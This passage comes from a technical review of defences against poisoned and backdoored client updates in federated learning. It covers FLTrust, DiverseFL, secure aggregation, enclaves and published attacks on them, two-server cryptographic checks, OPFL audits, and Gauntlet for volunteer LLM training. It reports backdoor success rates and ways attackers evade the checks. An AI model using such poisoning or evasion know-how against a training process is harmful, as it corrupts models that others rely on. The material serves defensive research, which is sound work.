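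Recent tests of FLTrust against backdoors disagree. In *Federated Art Chase*, ten clients with heterogeneous data fine-tuned the last layer of a sketch classifier, and the server had 1,000 root examples. When 30% of the clients were malicious, the backdoor worked on 21.9% of the attacked inputs under plain averaging and 1.8% under FLTrust. When half were malicious, the rates were 31.3% and 4.0%. FLTrust also cut the success rate of label flipping from 12.6% to 0.8%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

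The conditions favoured the defence because the attackers poisoned their data but otherwise followed the protocol, and they did not adapt to FLTrust. When every client was malicious, FLTrust gave no protection, as expected from its formula.

*Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports less favourable figures for FLTrust, which appear to be attack success rates. Across five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the rates were 4% to 9% with identically distributed data and 11% to 15% with a Dirichlet split. On Sentiment-140, a collection of tweets, they rose from 2–10% to 13–85%. Some of the increase may be ordinary error, because sentiment labels are usually just positive or negative, so a model that had learned badly would often give the attacker's answer by accident.

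The paper's explanation is that heterogeneity makes harmful and honest updates harder to tell apart. *KeTS* (2025), which proposes another defence, attributes the problem more to the root dataset, which diverges too far from the clients' data when those data are very uneven. The two explanations are compatible. A poor reference gradient lowers the honest clients' trust scores, which increases the attackers' share of the total.

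Checks without a reference gradient can have the same problem. In *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks*, the screen made both kinds of mistake more often when the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The share of malicious updates that passed rose from 4.2% to 11.5%, while the share of honest updates that passed fell from 90.3% to 76.9%. A looser threshold would admit more honest clients but also more attackers, so adjusting it could not have reversed both changes.

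Zhang and colleagues warn that most papers test a defence in isolation, with few attacks and inconsistent settings. This applies to much of the evidence here, since the figures come from different models, data splits and root datasets, and several come from researchers with a competing method. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests 17 defences against 15 attacks under common conditions. A similar test of DiverseFL would need to include clients that lie about their samples.

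## What the checks cost in privacy and computing

Federated learning lets clients keep their data, but DiverseFL requires each client to send some of it to the server. A hospital with 20,000 records would send 200 to 600 of them before training starts. FLTrust requires no client records, but its server needs access to every client's update, and an update can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it.

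The clearest case is softmax regression, where the gradient on one picture is the picture multiplied by the vector p − e_y. A server that receives this gradient can recover the picture, up to its brightness. It can also work out the label, because the entry for the labelled digit is the only negative one in that vector. Large batches mix many pictures together and deeper networks make the calculation harder, but Prakash and colleagues cite work showing that updates can still leak private information.

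### Secure aggregation hides what the checks need

The usual protection is secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that three clients have the updates 2, 3 and −1. The first and second share the mask 10, the first and third share −4, and the second and third share 7. They send

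2 + 10 − 4 = 8

3 − 10 + 7 = 0

−1 + 4 − 7 = −4

The masks hide the individual updates but cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total, 4. If the third client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 8 for the other two instead of 5. It then has to reconstruct the missing masks from pieces that the clients hold. Prakash and colleagues point out that this repair and the new masks needed for every round slow training.

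A server that sees only the sum cannot judge individual clients. In the five-client example, it would receive (3, 0) and could not tell whether D and E had cancelled each other or nobody had sent anything for the rare class. FLTrust could not compute trust scores, and the median and Krum would fail for the same reason. The server could still compare the sum with a reference gradient, but if the sum looked wrong, it could only discard the whole round, including the honest updates. Some earlier methods combined masks with a defence, but according to Prakash and colleagues, their overhead grows with the cube of the number of clients, and they rely on honest updates being similar.

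Masks don't protect updates perfectly either. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, which presents a design from Google, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) note that cryptographic aggregation is hard to scale and open to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many clients. A dishonest server that controlled every client but one could subtract its own clients' updates from the sum to obtain the remaining client's update.

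### The server's share of the work

DiverseFL's server has to imitate every client that takes part in a round. If there are n of them, each with a batch of m examples and a sample of s, the server's load is n·s/m times the work of one client. In the 23-client experiments, the batch was 10% of a client's data and the sample was 3% or 1%:

23 × 3/10 = 6.9

23 × 1/10 = 2.3

The number of local steps makes no difference, because the server takes as many as the clients do. Guiding updates increase the federation's total computing modestly, by s/m, or 30% with 3% samples, however many clients there are. But the clients work in parallel, while the server has to compute all the guiding updates itself. With 1,000 clients and 3% samples, it would do 300 times as much computing as any one client, and would keep them all waiting unless it had much faster hardware.

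FLTrust's server computes one reference gradient regardless of the number of clients. On MNIST, with 100 root examples and client batches of 260, this is less than half of one client's work. The server also compares each update with the reference gradient, which takes a few operations per parameter.

Tang and colleagues timed both parts for FLTrust and for their own method, FLAD, whose server also has to train its detection networks every round. They had 50 clients per round, plus 10 fake ones that an attacker had added, and 200 to 300 examples at the server. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. The times per round, in seconds, were:

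| Dataset | One client's training | FLTrust, server training | FLTrust, comparing and averaging | FLAD, server training | FLAD, comparing and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| FEMNIST | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.90 | 1.09 | 79.02 | 1.65 | 0.07 |

On the two handwriting datasets, the server took longer to train than a client did, so server training on even one small dataset can delay a round. The 79 seconds FLTrust took on CIFAR-10 seem to come from a flaw in the software, because plain averaging of the same updates took 0.06 seconds and a cosine needs only a few more operations per parameter. FLAD saves some time by examining only three layers of the network.

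### How many clients one enclave can serve

DiverseFL keeps the clients' samples in an enclave. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) lists three guarantees of enclaves: outsiders cannot see what the code is doing, they cannot interfere with it, and the enclave can prove to a remote client which program it is running (attestation). A DiverseFL client verifies that the program uses samples only to compute guiding updates, then sends its sample encrypted. The enclave also receives the clients' updates, runs both tests on them and averages those that pass. The clients need no masks, and the operator sees neither samples nor individual updates.

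Prakash and colleagues timed the computation of guiding updates on an Intel processor with SGX, Intel's enclave technology, and 128 MB of protected memory. The clients were Raspberry Pi 3 boards, which are small, low-cost computers, with a connection of 100 megabits per second. The number of clients one enclave can serve without delaying the round is the time a client needs to train and upload its update, divided by the time the enclave needs to compute one guiding update. With 1% samples, this number was 316 for the small MNIST network, 150 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and 119 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-100. With 3% samples, it ranged from 38 to 105.

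These counts are high largely because the clients are slow. If the clients were as fast as the enclave and uploads took no time, one enclave could serve m/s clients, which is 10 with 1% samples and 3.3 with 3%. The measured counts are 11 to 32 times as high, so a Raspberry Pi must have taken 11 to 32 times as long per image as the enclave, including the upload. A slower connection would raise the counts further, because the enclave would have more time while the clients upload.

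The hospitals in Prakash and colleagues' example would probably train on machines much faster than the enclave. If their computers only matched the enclave's speed, 23 hospitals with 3% samples would need seven enclaves. If graphics processors made the hospitals' computers 50 times faster, they would need about 350, because the SGX software of the time ran only on ordinary processors and the enclaves could not be sped up the same way. These counts cover only the guiding updates, not the enclave's other work, such as decrypting and averaging what the clients send.

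VGG-11 did not fit into 128 MB, so the enclave had to move parts of it in and out, but Prakash and colleagues note that newer Intel server processors can protect up to 1 TB. The server can also divide the clients among several enclaves, since each guiding update is independent of the others.

This kind of enclave would still be too slow for language models. By the earlier noise estimate, a server might need 200,000 tokens from each client. For a model with 1 billion parameters, computing a guiding gradient on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, at the usual six operations per parameter per token. A processor performing a trillion operations per second would need 20 minutes per client for each local step.

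### Physical attacks on enclaves

Prakash and colleagues excluded attacks that measure physical signals, such as power consumption or electromagnetic leaks. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers can also defeat enclaves by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Two teams first published such attacks on SGX, WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel (2025) notes that both assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as the third generation of its Xeon server line, which Prakash and colleagues recommended for its 1 TB of protected memory.

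In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended WireTap to newer machines with an attack called TEE.fail. It works against Intel's and AMD's current successors to SGX, which protect whole virtual machines. SecurityWeek reports that it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which might otherwise have made enclaves fast enough for large models. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls the attack cheap and simple, though the attacker must also control the machine's operating system.

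Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical access. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about remote hackers, but DiverseFL uses the enclave to protect clients from the server's operator, who controls the operating system, may own the machine, and so is better placed than anyone to carry out such an attack. Clients are safer if the enclave runs in another company's data centre, because the operator would then need that company's help.

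Broken attestation could do more damage than a leak from one machine. The researchers extracted the keys that processors use to sign their attestations. An operator with such a key could pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave. Clients would check the signature, find it valid and send their samples to the operator.

A breach would also expose more under DiverseFL than under secure aggregation alone, because DiverseFL's enclave holds raw records throughout training, while an enclave that only adds up updates can delete them after each round. Even if the sample is only 3% of a hospital's data, a patient whose record is in it loses as much privacy as if the hospital had sent everything.

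### Enclaves in deployed systems

Prakash and colleagues report that Meta and other companies already use enclaves in production to aggregate updates, and describe DiverseFL as the first method to combine this with a check for faulty clients when data are heterogeneous. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* called it an open question how to divide the work between enclaves, ordinary cloud servers and clients' devices.

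In Google's 2024 design, the server publishes its code so that outsiders can verify what the enclave does with people's data. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) explains that a phone can then allow only a fixed list of approved programs to process its uploads. Phones also no longer have to upload at the same time. The paper also presents a prototype that would apply the design to large models. There is little public evidence of how widely companies use such systems in 2026. A guiding-update check could in principle be one of the approved programs.

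However, clients that trust an enclave with 3% of their data might also trust it with the rest. The enclave could then train the model itself, and the server would not need to check any updates, though mislabelled data would remain a problem. In the experiments with 3% samples, training in the enclave would take only about 3.3 times as much computing as the guiding updates do. DiverseFL's compromise makes sense mainly when clients accept sharing a few records but not all of them, or when the enclave is fast enough to check the training but not to do it.

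### Two servers that each see half

Cryptography can replace the enclave if two servers share the work. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2025) run FLTrust so that neither server sees an update. Each client agrees on a random mask r with the second server and sends its masked update, g + r, to the first. The second server also holds the root dataset and computes the reference gradient g₀, which it shares with the first.

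To compute the inner product of g and g₀, the first server calculates (g + r)·g₀ and the second subtracts r·g₀. Suppose D sends the gradient (0, 1) for the rare class, masked with r = (5, −3). The first server receives (5, −2) and takes its inner product with the reference gradient g₀ = (0.75, 0.25), which is 3.25. The second server subtracts r·g₀ = 3 and gets 0.25, the correct inner product.

FLTrust also needs the update's length, which follows from

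‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(g + r)·r

In the example, this is 29 + 34 − 62 = 1. The last term is difficult to compute because it combines the masked update, which only the first server has, with the mask, which only the second has. So the second server encrypts the mask in a way that lets the first multiply and add the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The first server returns the encrypted total, and the second decrypts it. The second server obtains each update's length and its angle to the reference gradient, but no other information about the update.

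The encryption is slow. Qin and colleagues measured 2.9 milliseconds for one encrypted operation, about 58,000 times as long as an ordinary multiplication. A network with 11.2 million parameters would need one such operation per parameter, or nine hours per client in each round on a single processor core. To avoid this, the first server multiplies the masked update by a random matrix that compresses it to 1,120 numbers and roughly preserves its norm. The encrypted part then takes about three seconds. The compression affects only the check, because the servers average the updates at full size.

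Measured total computing fell by a factor of 25 to 35, far less than the 10,000-fold compression of the largest network might suggest. The work of compressing probably explains much of the difference. It takes 12.5 billion ordinary multiplications for that network, although Qin and colleagues call the computation negligible. At the speed they give, the multiplications take about ten minutes per client, which would limit the saving to a factor of about 50. A graphics processor could do them much faster. Traffic between the servers fell by a factor of about 17, and most of what remains is a weighted sum of the masks, which the second server has to send in full.

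When up to 40% of the clients were malicious, accuracy was as stable as with ordinary FLTrust. Ordinary FLTrust was still the fastest method because it encrypts nothing. All these factors compare the method with its own uncompressed version. The experiments used a security parameter of 512 bits. If this is the length of the encryption key, it is much too short for real use, since researchers broke a key of that length for a related system in 1999. Keys of 2,048 bits would make each encrypted operation at least ten times slower.

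The scheme protects clients only as long as the two servers don't collude, because together they could recover every update by subtracting the mask. It also adds little privacy to DiverseFL. The same arithmetic would work with a guiding gradient in place of the reference gradient, but the second server would need each client's sample in readable form to compute the guiding gradient.

Tang and colleagues built an encrypted version of FLAD that makes a similar assumption. The server runs its detection networks on encrypted updates, and a third party decrypts the results and the averaged model. This third party must not collude with the server or any client. Accuracy on MNIST was about 97% with identically distributed data and 95% with heterogeneous data, almost the same as without encryption. Tang and colleagues give no timings. MNIST is also an easy case, because the largest of the three layers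 FLAD examines in the MNIST model has only 5,000 weights, which keeps the detection networks fairly small.

### Replaying some of the clients' work

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, published in September, check clients by repeating some of their training steps exactly. A round has four stages:

1. Before training starts, each client publishes a commitment to its data, in the order in which it will use them. A commitment is a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing but prevents the client from changing the data later.
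2. In each round, the client trains on the next batch, publishes a commitment to its gradient, and gives the gradient to a committee of verifiers in secret shares. Each member's share looks random by itself.
3. A random draw then selects some of the clients for an audit. They also share the batch they used, and the committee repeats the training step jointly without any member seeing the data.
4. If the two gradients differ by more than a set tolerance, the server leaves out the client's gradient, and the client loses part or all of a deposit.

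The replay uses the same batch as the client, so there is no sampling noise and OPFL has to allow only for rounding differences between the two computations. Su and colleagues measured these differences over 100 honest steps and added a safety margin.

The tests covered an image classifier and two language models, the larger with 600 million parameters. The check caught every reversed, enlarged or reused gradient and flagged no honest one. It also caught every attack designed to stay within the tolerance. However, the tests assumed that the committee audits every step, while the method saves time by auditing only a few.

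To estimate computing time, five clients trained a network with 61,700 parameters for 1,000 rounds, one image at a time. Replaying all 5,000 steps would take about 1,920 seconds, and replaying 1% of them takes 19.49 seconds. These figures are partly estimates and leave out communication and commitments. A full replay takes nearly 0.4 seconds per image on this tiny network. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, a batch of 300 would take about two minutes per audited client.

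With so few audits, OPFL has to rely on deterrence. A client that skips its work in 100 of 1,000 rounds has a 63% chance of being caught if 1% of updates are audited, and is almost certain to be caught if 10% are. Su and colleagues calculate that at the 1% rate, a deposit of 1.76 times the value of the skipped work is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But an attacker who wants to ruin the model may need only one bad update, which has a 99% chance of escaping an audit at that rate. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the gain from an attack can exceed the value of the saved computing and is hard to estimate. Deterrence also can't prevent hardware faults. At a 1% audit rate, most corrupted updates from a hospital's failing computer would get through, and the hospital might lose its deposit for an honest fault.

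OPFL verifies that a client did the work but doesn't check whether its data were good. It caught label flipping because the client had first committed to the correct labels. The hospital with the swapped diagnoses would still pass. Su and colleagues leave such cases to defences like FLTrust, which would again need access to individual updates or have to use a scheme like the two-server one.

### When the checker assigns the data

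Clients don't have to disclose anything if the checker chose the training data. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scoring system that takes this approach to training language models with unvetted volunteers. In each round, a validator assigns every contributor a portion of the public training text and pays contributors according to how much their updates help.

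The validator measures how far a contributor's update Δ lowers the loss L on some text D:

score(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where β is a small step size. Zeno's score starts from the same fall in loss. Gauntlet computes it twice, once on the text assigned to the contributor and once on random other text. An update should help most on the text that produced it, so the first score should usually be higher. The validator keeps a running average of the sign of the difference, which is positive for contributors who use their assigned text and close to zero for those who ignore it.

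This addresses the copying attack, against which FLTrust has no defense. A copied update helps no more on the copier's assigned text than on any other text, so the copier's average stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies each contributor's average by a rating of how useful their updates have been, and combines the updates of the 15 contributors with the best results.

Like DiverseFL, Gauntlet tests each client on a sample of the data the client should have used, but it compares losses instead of gradients. This takes less computation, because the validator only has to run the model, not train it. The validator also examines just five contributors per round, so this part of its work doesn't grow with the number of contributors. However, a contributor can send a bad update before the validator examines that contributor. Gauntlet limits the damage by scaling all updates to equal length, but Lidin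 and colleagues concede that some malicious behaviour may never be detected.

The 2025 Gauntlet paper describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained over 20,000 rounds, that did about as well on standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. *Covenant-72B* (2026), by an overlapping team, used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Open participation therefore did not prevent successful training, but it is unclear how many serious attacks the system faced. The 2025 paper's controlled simulations included a contributor that processed extra data and one that fell three rounds behind, but no attacker.

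Assigning the data also removes heterogeneity, since Lidin and colleagues assume every contributor's text has the same distribution. Hospitals cannot use this approach because their records are private and differ between hospitals.
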